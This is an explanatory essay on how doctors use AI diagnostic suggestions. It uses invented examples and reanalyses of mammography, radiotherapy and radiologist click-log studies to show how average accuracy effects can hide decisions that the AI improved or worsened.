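# How experts reach different decisions from the same AI suggestion, and what average effects leave out

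## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Doctors increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software to help make diagnoses. The software analyses a scan or a patient's record and returns a suggestion, such as a score, a diagnosis or a treatment, and the doctor makes the final decision. To test whether this helps, researchers usually run an experiment in which doctors decide some cases with the suggestion and some without it, then compare how often the doctors were right.

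Suppose software gives a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, a suspicion score of 2. One radiologist thinks a score of 2 or higher warrants a biopsy, while a colleague would want at least a 3. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, use this example to argue that a score alone has no shared meaning, and they expect even a single radiologist to change her reading of a 2 as she gets used to the software. They offer no measurements to support this, but doctors' own accounts of their work vary in much the same way. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a qualitative study of chest X-ray diagnosis, several radiologists described reading the film, forming a preliminary diagnosis, looking at the AI's output and then going back to the film. Cancer doctors, according to *Intricacies of human–AI interaction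 in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), may disregard the AI because they do not believe in it, or may weigh its recommendations case by case. When doctors must press a button to see the software's suggestion, some will never press it.

So specialists with the same scan and the same score can reach different decisions, and two who reach the same decision may have got there differently. For this reason, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* that researchers need to explore how experts get from an input, such as a wrong suggestion, to an outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis, and not only whether one leads to the other.

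That claim has two parts. The first is that knowing the input and the average outcome does not tell anyone how the experts decided. This is close to arithmetic, so a small invented example is enough to show it. The second is that knowing how they decided helps to predict results better or improve them. This is an empirical claim and could turn out false. If experts decided in many different ways but all responded to better or worse software in the same way, a hospital would have little use for records of how they decided, though the records would interest psychologists.

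### What an average effect measures

The smallest unit here is one expert deciding one case. She could decide after seeing the AI suggestion, or she could make an *unaided decision*, without seeing any suggestion. Each decision is right or wrong against a *reference standard*, the answer that researchers count as correct, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the consensus of a panel. Statisticians call the two possible results *potential outcomes*, and the difference between them is the effect of the AI on her decision.

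Nobody can observe that difference, because the radiologist reads a given mammogram at a given time either with the score or without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it.

One is to assume that the unit stays the same between two measurements. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off is confident of having seen both outcomes, because the first flick doesn't change how the room responds to the second. A radiologist who reads the same scan twice may well remember it, and once she has committed to an answer, she may treat the suggestion differently than if she had not yet answered. Many experiments in this field still make this assumption when they ask for a first answer, then show the suggestion, and treat the first answer as the unaided decision.

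The other way is to compare averages instead of single decisions. Researchers randomly assign which experts and cases get the AI, then subtract the mean accuracy without it from the mean accuracy with it. The result estimates the *average treatment effect*, which is the mean difference in outcome between deciding with the AI and deciding without it, over all experts and cases in the study. If experts can leave the suggestion unopened, "with the AI" means only that it was available. Subtracting the means works because the difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences.

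But gains and losses cancel in such an average. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine the twenty members of Zeus's extended family as candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six people and save six others. The individual effects are enough to compute the average, as van Buuren's textbook section *Need for individual causal effects* points out, but they cannot be recovered from it.

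### One hundred decisions

Suppose a group of specialists makes 100 decisions and would get 70 of them right without AI. With the AI, they get 10 of the other 30 right, and these are *rescued decisions*. They also get 10 of the original 70 wrong, and these are *spoiled decisions*.

| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right unaided** | 60 | 10 (spoiled) | 70 |
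| **Wrong unaided** | 10 (rescued) | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

An experiment that compares accuracy with and without the AI finds 70 correct decisions in each condition. The average effect is zero, although 20 decisions changed and 10 patients got a wrong answer that they would not have got without the AI. The totals alone set only bounds on how many correct decisions became wrong. They would have been the same if the specialists had never looked at the suggestions.

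Specialists who are right 70 times in 100 on their own will show an average effect of zero from AI software if they never look at its suggestions. They will show the same average effect if they copy every suggestion from software that is also right 70 times in 100. If the hospital then installs a version that is right 85 times in 100, the specialists who copy will rise to 85, while those who never look will stay at 70. If a faulty update instead lowers the software to 55, the copiers will fall to 55 and the others will still be at 70. The hospital could not have predicted these differences from the average effect, which was zero for both groups before the change.

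Attempts at improvement would also affect the two groups differently. In the group with 10 rescued and 10 spoiled decisions, preventing half of the spoiled ones without losing any rescues would raise accuracy from 70 to 75 percent. The group that never looks has no spoiled decisions to prevent, so the hospital would first have to get those specialists to open the suggestions. Few real experts copy every suggestion or ignore every one, and only data can show how they mix the two.

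### Pathways, and how researchers record them

A *decision pathway* is the sequence of steps an expert takes from the case and the AI suggestion to a final decision. The chest radiologists, for example, look at the film, make a preliminary diagnosis, check the AI output and then look at the film again. A radiologist who looks at the score before the film follows a different pathway, even if she writes the same report.

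A pathway can end in partial acceptance of an AI suggestion. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive care clinicians make treatment decisions on real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening condition for which treatment varies widely between doctors. The clinicians sometimes ignored the AI and sometimes trusted it, but often they followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. A study that counts only "agreed" and "disagreed" has no category for these partial decisions.

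To see pathways, researchers use *process tracing*, which means recording the steps of a decision as the expert makes it. They may log clicks, track eye movements, ask the expert to think aloud or collect several answers in succession. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists staged lung cancer, which means they judged from scans how far it had spread. Each radiologist gave an initial staging, could revise it after seeing a mock AI recommendation, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation of that recommendation, so the researchers could tell at which step an answer changed.

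Thinking aloud produces less orderly material but shows more of the reasoning. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians who talked through their decisions sometimes used the pieces of information in the AI interface to interpret a patient's measurements, and at other times to judge the patient's overall state or test a treatment plan. Their final answers alone would not have shown these different uses.

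### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the four situations

*Over-reliance* means following wrong suggestions, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. These definitions go by outcome, but not everyone in the field uses them. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues define over-reliance as agreeing with the AI with little or no reflection, and under-reliance as disagreeing with it in the same way. The two sets of definitions can classify the same decision differently. A radiologist who studies a wrong suggestion for five minutes and then accepts it has over-relied by outcome but not by reflection. If she accepts a right suggestion without looking at the image, she has over-relied only by the reflection definition. The outcome definitions are more practical in that researchers can apply them without knowing what anyone was thinking.

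What an expert ought to do with a suggestion depends on two facts, whether her first opinion is right and whether the suggestion is right. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, crossed the two in a table, which looks like this in plain terms:

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First opinion right** | Keep the opinion; the suggestion confirms it | Keep the opinion and discard the suggestion |
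| **First opinion wrong** | Change the opinion and accept the suggestion | Doubt both and examine the case again |

The expert cannot see which cell she is in, only whether the suggestion agrees with her. If it disagrees, she may be in the cell where she should give way or the one where she should hold firm, and she cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. Unless she has some way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, general advice to trust the software more, or less, will therefore help in one of these cells and do harm in the other.

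Agreement between the expert and the AI carries a danger that is harder to notice. Jussupow and colleagues call the case where both are wrong the worst one, because nothing alerts the expert to the problem. They name no desirable behaviour for it, so the entry in the table above is what a patient would want. One of the chest radiologists, with 18 years of experience, described her habit: "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done." That is sensible when two independent readings agree on the right spot, but if both have picked the wrong one, the AI's suggestion removes the last reason to look again.

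Researchers disagree about how to score this situation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts a wrong final decision after a wrong suggestion as over-reliance even if the person held the same wrong opinion beforehand. Another ten used a newer scheme that leaves such cases out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first decision already agrees with the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final answer. The newer scheme seems better for attributing a change to the AI, but it misses experts who stopped searching because the software agreed with them.

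The table has other limits. It works best when only two answers are possible, because on a five-point scale the expert and the software can both be wrong and still disagree. Rescues and spoiled decisions can also come from unexpected cells. For example, a wrong suggestion can send an expert back to the scan, where she finds the right answer herself.

More seriously, the table applies only when the person has formed an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this explicit by assuming, in its formal definition, that the person can make her own prediction and that she consults the AI before deciding. Those assumptions make the mathematics possible but exclude both the doctor who never opens the suggestion and the one who starts from it and never forms a view of her own. Most experiments ensure a first opinion by asking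 participants for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so there is much less evidence on how trained experts decide than the size of the reliance literature suggests.

### Experts, cases and routes

*Heterogeneous effects* are effects of the same AI that differ between experts, cases, or both. The usual examples compare people, as when *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes inexperienced programmers who gain a lot from AI assistance and expert programmers who gain nothing or even slow down. Differences between cases deserve as much attention, because the same AI may help a person on one case and hurt them on the next.

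The 100 decisions show why it is useful to keep these separate. Suppose they come from ten specialists who each read the same ten scans. The AI might rescue two decisions for each of five specialists and spoil two for each of the other five. The variation is then between experts, and a hospital that gave the AI only to the first five would get 80 decisions right instead of 70. Alternatively, the suggestion on scan 4 might rescue all ten specialists' decisions and the suggestion on scan 7 might spoil all ten. Every specialist then has one rescued and one spoiled decision, so choosing which specialists get the AI would not increase the number of right decisions. The hospital would need to recognise scans like scan 7 in advance, which is a different and probably harder problem.

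The third thing that can vary is the route, which is how an expert gets from the suggestion to a decision, rather than an effect. Two radiologists may both be right on scan 4, one because the suggestion prompted her to recheck the image, where she found the lesion, and the other because he copied the answer. Their results are identical, so dividing the results by expert or by case can't show that their routes differed. The difference matters when the AI suggests a lesion that isn't there, because rechecking the image gives her a chance to notice the error.

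How people use an AI's judgement can change accuracy even when the software stays the same. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge independently and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. People at every skill level were more accurate with ordinary advice than without it. By the study's model estimates, the independent procedure beat ordinary advice by 8 percentage points for people of low accuracy, 3.2 points for the middle group and 1.9 points for the most accurate. Some of that gain may come from the tiebreaker's extra judgement rather than from having the person and the AI judge independently.

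## Two studies where no average effect concealed large changes

A British trial of breast screening software from the early 2000s closely resembles the example of the 100 invented decisions. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) had 50 trained readers judge mammograms from 180 women, once with the software and once without it. On average, the software made no detectable difference. Another team later analyzed the data decision by decision and concluded that the software had helped with some decisions and harmed others. They were probably right that it influenced the readers, but the evidence for their most striking claim, that it hindered the most skilled readers, is much weaker.

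### How the prompts worked

The software, R2 ImageChecker, analysed a digitised mammogram and marked regions that might contain a sign of cancer. These marks, called prompts, appeared on a paper printout that the reader consulted after looking at the film. The makers intended prompts only to keep readers from overlooking something, and the reader still had to judge whether a marked region was suspicious. Most normal mammograms in the trial had at least one prompt, so a prompt alone was weak evidence of cancer.

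Sixty of the 180 women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which were diagnosed later. The software correctly marked 45 of the 60. Each reader judged every case twice, once with the software's prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The unaided decision was therefore a separate reading, not a first answer given moments before the prompts appeared. Each time, readers chose one of four answers ranging from "recall" (calling the woman back for further tests) to "no recall".

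Taylor and colleagues found no significant change in the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of normal cases they did not recall). *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, a later paper by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), gives counts showing that readers missed 24.7 percent of cancers without prompts and 24.2 percent with them. Of the 741 misses without prompts, 314 were on cancers that the software had marked correctly. If the prompts had led readers to recall all of those, and they had still recalled every cancer they found without prompts, they would have missed only 14.3 percent.

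To check whether the readers had ignored the prompts, Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions on the same case and counted the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Case and software output | Wrong unaided, right with prompts | Right unaided, wrong with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 147 | 113 |
| Cancer, missed by the software | 73 | 89 |
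| Normal, no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| Normal, at least one prompt | 443 | 495 |

On the cancers, 220 decisions got better and 202 got worse, out of 2,988 pairs. The average shows only the net gain of 18.

The prompts may not have caused all of the 220 changes for the better and 202 for the worse. A reader who looks at the same difficult film in two different weeks may change her mind even without prompts. Nobody in the trial read the films twice without them, so the trial cannot show how often this happens. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) conceded in an earlier paper on the same data, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, that they could not exclude random error as the source of the changes.

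The table contains some evidence that the changes were not just inconsistency. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse when the software was right, and the reverse held when it was wrong. If readers had only been wavering, the two kinds of change should have been about equally common in both situations. For cancers, the odds that a change was for the worse were 1.58 times as high when the software had missed the cancer (p = 0.03), and the pattern was far stronger for normal cases. These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats every decision as independent although each reader and each film contributed many.

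The clearest effect was one the makers had not designed for. On normal mammograms without prompts, readers wrongly recalled 15.5 percent unaided and 9.7 percent when they could see that the software had marked nothing. On cancers the software had missed, readers missed 57.1 percent unaided and 59.4 percent with it, a difference well within chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that readers used the software, but much weaker evidence that it led them to miss cancers.

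### What readers did when the software marked nothing

Alberdi and colleagues wanted more cases in which the software had failed, so for their 2004 paper they assembled a new set of 60 mammograms with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the set with prompts and recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. To find out whether the films were simply very hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without prompts, who recalled 68 percent. When the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram, the figures were 61 percent with prompts and 73 percent without. The gap was widest for cancers on films where the software had placed no prompts. Readers using the software recalled 33 percent of these, and readers without it recalled 54 percent.

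The two groups of readers were not randomised, so the prompts may not have caused all of this apparently serious harm. Twelve of the 20 readers who saw prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who did not. The readers with prompts also did somewhat worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where prompts should have helped (81 against 90 percent, not significant), and they recalled slightly fewer normal cases. A group that was more reluctant to recall anyone would produce part of this pattern, but that reluctance would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider on cancers the software had not marked.

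Another study of computer-aided detection, reported in the magazine Patient Care, had similar results. Among visible masses that the software had not marked, doctors identified 37.4 percent of the cancers without the software and 30.1 percent with it. Among marked masses, they identified 82.7 percent without it and 83.1 percent with it.

Observers who sat with readers during the British research saw how this could happen. One reader, thinking aloud, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and then decided to recall the patient. She had already seen the feature and used the prompt as a second opinion. Others took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. This was partly reasonable, because most films had prompts and a film without one was more likely to be normal. But the software tended to miss the same cancers as the readers did, so the absence of a prompt was least reliable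 in the cases where readers were most likely to want reassurance.

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell from the recall decisions alone whether readers saw a suspicious feature and dismissed it, or searched less carefully because the software had marked nothing. In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked what they saw. They found that about 13.5 percent of the recalls on the less obvious cancers were for the wrong feature. The reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere, and the trial had counted the decision as correct. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without. At the level of individual features, readers were more likely to examine a spot if it had a prompt, less likely to detect a cancer that lacked one, and more likely to classify a harmless spot as cancer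 if the software had marked it.

The choice of films could evidently change the average. Taylor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 35 readers and a set of films meant to favour the software. The set contained 44 cancers that readers had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78 to 81 percent, just short of significance. So the same product came out neutral on one set and slightly helpful on another. It seemed harmful on a set full of its failures, though that comparison was between different readers.

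### The split by skill and difficulty

The reanalysis that gave most attention to individual differences came later. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, gave each cancer in the original trial a difficulty score *d*, the fraction of readers who missed it without prompts. They gave each reader a skill score *s*, calculated from her unprompted readings as

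*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A reader who recalls every cancer and no normal case scores 1, and one who recalls cancers and normal cases at the same rate scores 0. The actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

They then fitted two regression models to estimate the probability that a reader of skill *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, one without prompts and one with them. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the estimated effect of the software for any combination of reader and cancer. Povyakalo and colleagues plotted this effect, looked for where it changed sign, and drew dividing lines at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5. Finally, they used the raw decisions to compare sensitivity within the resulting groups.

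| Readers and cancers | Cancers recalled unaided | Change with prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | 1,776 of 1,977 (89.8%) | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | 193 of 659 (29.3%) | not reported |
| 6 most skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | 248 of 269 (92.2%) | not reported |
| 6 most skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | 36 of 89 (40.4%) | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

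Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the trial found no overall effect because systematic gains and losses cancelled out. This is less convincing once the group sizes are taken into account. A gain of 1.6 percentage points on 1,977 decisions is about 32 more cancers recalled, while a loss of 14.5 points on 89 decisions is about 13 fewer. The loss therefore offsets only about 40% of the gain, and both are small compared with the 422 cancer decisions that changed. Most of those changes are still unexplained, and ordinary inconsistency may account for many of them.

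The 14.5-point figure may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the dividing lines using the same data they then used to measure the effect. Drawing a line where the effect appears to change sign tends to exaggerate the difference between the two sides, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. The estimate also rests on only six readers. When the team repeated the check on other subsets, the six did significantly worse with prompts on the cancers that screening had originally missed, but not on the cancers that the software had missed. If wrong output misled them, the harm should have been easiest to see in the second group.

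Another problem is that readers picked for their high scores on one reading will tend to score lower on the next, with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unimportant because the correlation between readers' skill scores and their unaided sensitivity was not significant (p = 0.08). That is weak evidence, and on the harder cancers, where the loss appeared, the six did have higher unaided sensitivity than the rest, so their scores had more room to fall. In their 2008 paper, they had avoided the problem by averaging skill and difficulty over both conditions. That analysis supports the gain for less accurate readers, although the gain was largest on subtle cancers, not easy ones.

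Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between able and less able readers and found no evidence of one. Povyakalo and colleagues call their own analysis exploratory, which seems right. The loss among the best readers is a hypothesis worth testing on other films, with new readers whose skill has been measured beforehand, but it doesn't justify taking the software away from a hospital's best radiologists.

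### Radiation doses without a right answer

Every case in the mammography trial had a proven outcome, but the radiotherapy study, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, dealt with a treatment decision that has no simple right answer. Partway through a course of radiotherapy, clinicians looked at how a patient's tumour had responded and chose the dose for the remaining sessions. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also more likely to injure healthy tissue, so two competent doctors can weigh the risks differently and choose different doses. Nobody can look up what would have happened to a past patient at a different dose, so it is impossible to count the decisions that the AI made better or worse, only to measure whether clinicians changed their doses and in which direction.

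Nine clinicians chose radiation doses for eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians chose doses for nine liver cancer patients, making 72 decisions for each disease. Four clinicians took part in both. Doses could range from 1.5 to 4 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session for lung cancer, where 2 is standard, and from 1 to 15 for liver cancer, where 10 is standard. Each clinician entered a dose, saw the AI's recommended dose and its estimates of tumour control and complications across the whole range, then entered a dose again.

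The researchers used a matched-pair randomization test to check whether the AI influenced the doses. If it had no influence, the two doses that a clinician entered for one patient could just as well have come in the opposite order. The test repeatedly swaps the doses at random within each pair and counts how often the average difference, relative to its spread, is at least as large as in the real data. If that happens often, chance could explain the difference. The researchers ran the test separately for each clinician and each patient, and most results were not significant.

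Yet the clinicians had changed 41 of the 72 lung doses (57 percent) and 34 of the 72 liver doses (47 percent). Individual clinicians in the lung group changed anywhere from none to all of their doses, and those in the liver group changed 22 to 67 percent.

Both results could arise if a clinician's increases and decreases cancelled in the average, as the rescued and spoiled decisions did in the invented example. But within each disease, most changes in this study went in one direction. For lung cancer, 31 of the 41 changes were increases, and for liver cancer, 25 of the 34 were decreases. If the researchers had pooled the two diseases, the 40 increases and 35 decreases would have cancelled much more fully.

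The small number of decisions in each test probably mattered more. Doses that a clinician leaves unchanged don't count in the test. If she changes five doses, all upward, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, because two of the 32 possible combinations of up and down are that extreme (all up and all down). She would need at least six changes in the same direction to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. No liver clinician changed more than six doses, and for most of them a significant result was impossible however strongly the AI had influenced them.

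### What went with a changed dose, and what might have happened anyway

Clinicians changed their doses more when the AI's recommendation was further from their first choice, and they usually moved toward the recommendation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they show no such tendency, was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. Final doses were also closer to the recommendation when clinicians trusted it more (correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver). This is partly a result of how trust was measured, because two of the five points on the trust scale came from agreeing with the recommended dose.

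Clinicians who trusted the AI did not always change their doses. One of the two who changed no lung doses gave the AI the highest trust rating for every patient. The other wrote that there were "multiple level 1 trials showing no benefit of dose escalation", meaning that there was already good evidence against higher doses in lung cancer. The second clinician also took part in the liver study, and lowered one patient's dose from 7 to 4 gray per session after the AI recommended 4.2. The unchanged lung doses therefore reflected this clinician's opinion about one treatment rather than a general refusal to use AI.

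Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The researchers counted any difference between the two doses as an adjustment, however small, and the second page did not display the first dose. A clinician who could not remember her first dose exactly, or who reconsidered it, would have counted as adjusting. The correlation between the changes and the AI's recommendation does not rule this out. If her first dose was unusually low for her, her second dose and the AI's recommendation would probably both be higher, so she would seem to have moved toward the AI even if she had ignored it.

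Forgetting should have been a smaller problem here than in the mammography trial, though, because the second answer came directly after the first rather than at least a week later. Two clinicians reproduced all eight of their lung doses exactly. The clinicians also agreed with each other a little more after seeing the AI, which random drift would not be expected to cause. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver. These figures are very uncertain, and closer agreement need not mean better doses. The researchers saw signs of overall improvement when they scored the changed doses by the software's own estimates of tumour control and complications. But the AI had learned to recommend doses that score well on those estimates, so moving toward its advice would tend to raise the score even if the estimates were wrong.

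The AI probably caused many of the changes, given the written remarks and the consistent directions, but nobody can measure its share because no clinicians entered each dose twice without seeing the AI's suggestion in between.

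## Mammogram readers whose every click was recorded

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues built a website that recorded what radiologists looked at before they answered, which neither the breast screening trial nor the radiotherapy study did. On the site, 92 radiologists read mammograms with help from what they believed was AI software. The output stayed hidden until a radiologist clicked to open it, so the site could log what each radiologist opened and when. The logs show that radiologists reached both right and wrong answers in several ways. The AI's effect on accuracy is much harder to learn from the logs, because every radiologist could open its suggestions.

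### The task

The radiologists scored each breast on BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a scale from the American College of Radiology (ACR) that ties each score to a next step. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines the five categories that the experiment used.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
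| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another look in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | From 2% to just under 95% | Tissue diagnosis, such as a biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |

A one-point error can be serious or trivial. A radiologist who scores a 4 as a 3 tells a woman who needs a biopsy to come back in six months, while one who scores a 5 as a 4 still sends the patient for a biopsy. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to the same next step, so the researchers included no breasts with a true score of 1.

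The reference standard came from the original clinical reports, which were based on two readings, and a third reader who confirmed them. A "correct" decision in this experiment therefore matches the category those readers chose, whether or not the woman turned out to have cancer. Choosing the correct category doesn't guarantee the right treatment either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, trainees sometimes chose the right category despite seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

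Every radiologist read the same 15 mammograms in the same order and could not go back. With two breasts per mammogram, that made 2,760 decisions across all the radiologists. The researchers wrote the 30 suggestions themselves, without an AI, and made eight of them wrong, each in a different mammogram. Four were too high and four too low; six were off by one point and two by two points. The researchers kept most errors small because they worried that radiologists who noticed large ones would stop taking the suggestions seriously.

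Besides the suggestion, most radiologists could open two kinds of explanation. One was a heatmap, a coloured overlay with red where cancer was likely and green where it was not. The other was a bar chart showing how much each "case attribute", such as the patient's age or the shape or margin of a mass, supposedly raised or lowered the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and rated the attributes by hand.

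The participants had training and experience in BI-RADS scoring, but few were breast specialists with a heavy caseload. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71 percent had never used AI or older computer-aided detection. Two-thirds worked in Iran and the rest in Europe. They used their own computers, whose screens may have been worse than those in a hospital reading room.

### Seven groups and no detectable difference

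The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of seven groups. To test explanations, they let one group open only the suggestion, a second open the suggestion and the heatmap, and a third open the suggestion, the heatmap and the case attributes. To test attitudes, they gave the other four groups both explanations but showed them different videos before they started. One group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, one about its weaknesses, one about both, and one watched no video.

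Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to radiologists' errors. This part of the study is the best suited to showing cause and effect because the radiologists were randomly assigned to groups. But the groups averaged only about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The study barely tested the case attributes, because radiologists who could open them did so for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of readings. It tested the heatmaps better, since radiologists opened them in 83 percent of the readings where they had the option. But a radiologist drew each heatmap by hand and there was no software, so the heatmaps could not show where software had gone wrong.

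A smaller experiment with a real model had a different result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision, they followed 36.1 percent of the shifted recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them.

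That is a large drop, but the alteration may have contributed to it. If the researchers changed the recommendation and left the heatmap alone, the two could conflict, and an attentive reader would notice. When a model makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap would more often fit that mistake. The readings with heatmaps also came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The two experiments do not settle whether heatmaps protect radiologists from an AI's real errors.

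Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that the videos affected some decision pathways even though they didn't affect overall error. For example, of the correct decisions in which the radiologist never opened the suggestion, 1 percent came from the group that saw the positive video and 25 percent from the group that saw the mixed video. But that 25 percent is only about 66 decisions. A radiologist who never opened a suggestion and was right as often as the average for unopened ones would contribute about 18, so four such people in the mixed-video group could account for all of them.

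The experiment happens to include a check on how much groups differ by luck, because the group with both explanations in the first set and the group without a video in the second set received exactly the same treatment. One rare error, scoring a breast too high after opening a suggestion that was too low, occurred in the group with both explanations but never in the group without a video.

The radiologists' experience with AI made no significant difference either. The mean error was 0.05 points for those with little experience and 0.06 for those with more. At least 36 percent of all decisions were off by a point or more, so the means are this small only because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. If one group had made more errors in both directions, the means might not have shown it. The two groups probably differed little in this way, because the spread of their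 errors was nearly the same (standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.84).

### Accuracy, and what the radiologists opened

The radiologists got 64 percent of their decisions right, compared with 73 percent for the suggestions. They scored 78 percent of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong suggestions the researchers chose. Their errors usually went in the same direction as the suggestion's. When the suggestion was too low, 73 percent of their scores were too low, and when it was too high, 58 percent were too high.

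The radiologists opened the suggestion in 84 percent of readings. Their decisions were right 65 percent of the time when they opened it and 61 percent when they did not. Because they chose when to look, the four-point difference does not measure the benefit of the AI. If they skipped the suggestion mainly on easy mammograms, their unaided accuracy on the others would have been below 61 percent, and the comparison understates how much the AI helped. If hurried or careless readers skipped it more often, the comparison overstates the help. There are signs of both. Most of the correct decisions without the suggestion were on clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts, and readings without it were also shorter than average, whether right or wrong.

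The logs also show the order in which radiologists opened things before deciding.

| What the radiologist opened | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Heatmap, then suggestion | 52% |
| Suggestion only | 23% |
| Suggestion, then heatmap | 9% |
| Heatmap only | 8% |
| Neither | 8% |

Most radiologists who used both the heatmap and the AI's score opened the heatmap first. Some of the variation in what radiologists opened was not their choice, because one of the seven groups had no heatmap. The published percentages imply that this group accounted for about 17 percent of readings. At least 9 of the 23 percentage points for "suggestion only" must therefore come from radiologists whose only other option was to open nothing.

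A click shows that the suggestion appeared on the screen, but not whether the radiologist already had a score in mind or what she thought of the AI's. Other researchers have had doctors think aloud to learn this. The website did record when each radiologist entered her first score and how often she changed it before submitting. The mammogram researchers could have used these records to separate radiologists who formed an opinion first from those who started with the AI's, but they did not use them to define their pathways.

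### The routes to right and wrong scores

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues sorted the decisions by result and then by route. They use "over-diagnosis" for a score that is too high and "under-diagnosis" for one that is too low. Each share in the table is a percentage of the decisions with that result, and the times are compared with an average of 79 seconds.

| Route | Share | Average time | Experience |
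|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct (64% of all decisions)** | | | |
| Opened a right suggestion and agreed | 76% | No pattern | No pattern |
| Opened a wrong suggestion and rejected it | 13% | 89 s | Relatively most common among those reading under 5 or over 50 mammograms a week |
| Did not open the suggestion | 15% | 63 s | 48% by those reading 5 to 20 a week |
| **Over-diagnosed (20%)** | | | |
| Opened a suggestion that was too high and also scored too high | About 33% | 113 s | No pattern |
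| Opened a right suggestion and scored higher | 46% | 95 s | No pattern |
| Opened a suggestion that was too low but scored too high | 5% | 59 s | None by those reading over 50 a week |
| Did not open the suggestion | 17% | 59 s | None by those reading over 50 a week |
| Scored three points too high | 7% | 95 s | Only those who had read no mammograms for six months |
| **Under-diagnosed (16%)** | | | |
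| Opened a suggestion that was too low and also scored too low | 54% | 75 s | All levels |
| Opened a right suggestion and scored lower | About 25% | 82 s | 95% by those reading at least 5 a week |
| Opened a suggestion that was too high but scored too low | 4% | 98 s | None by those reading over 50 a week |
| Did not open the suggestion | 18% | 67 s | No pattern in mammography experience |
| Scored three points too low | 5 decisions | Not reported | Not reported |

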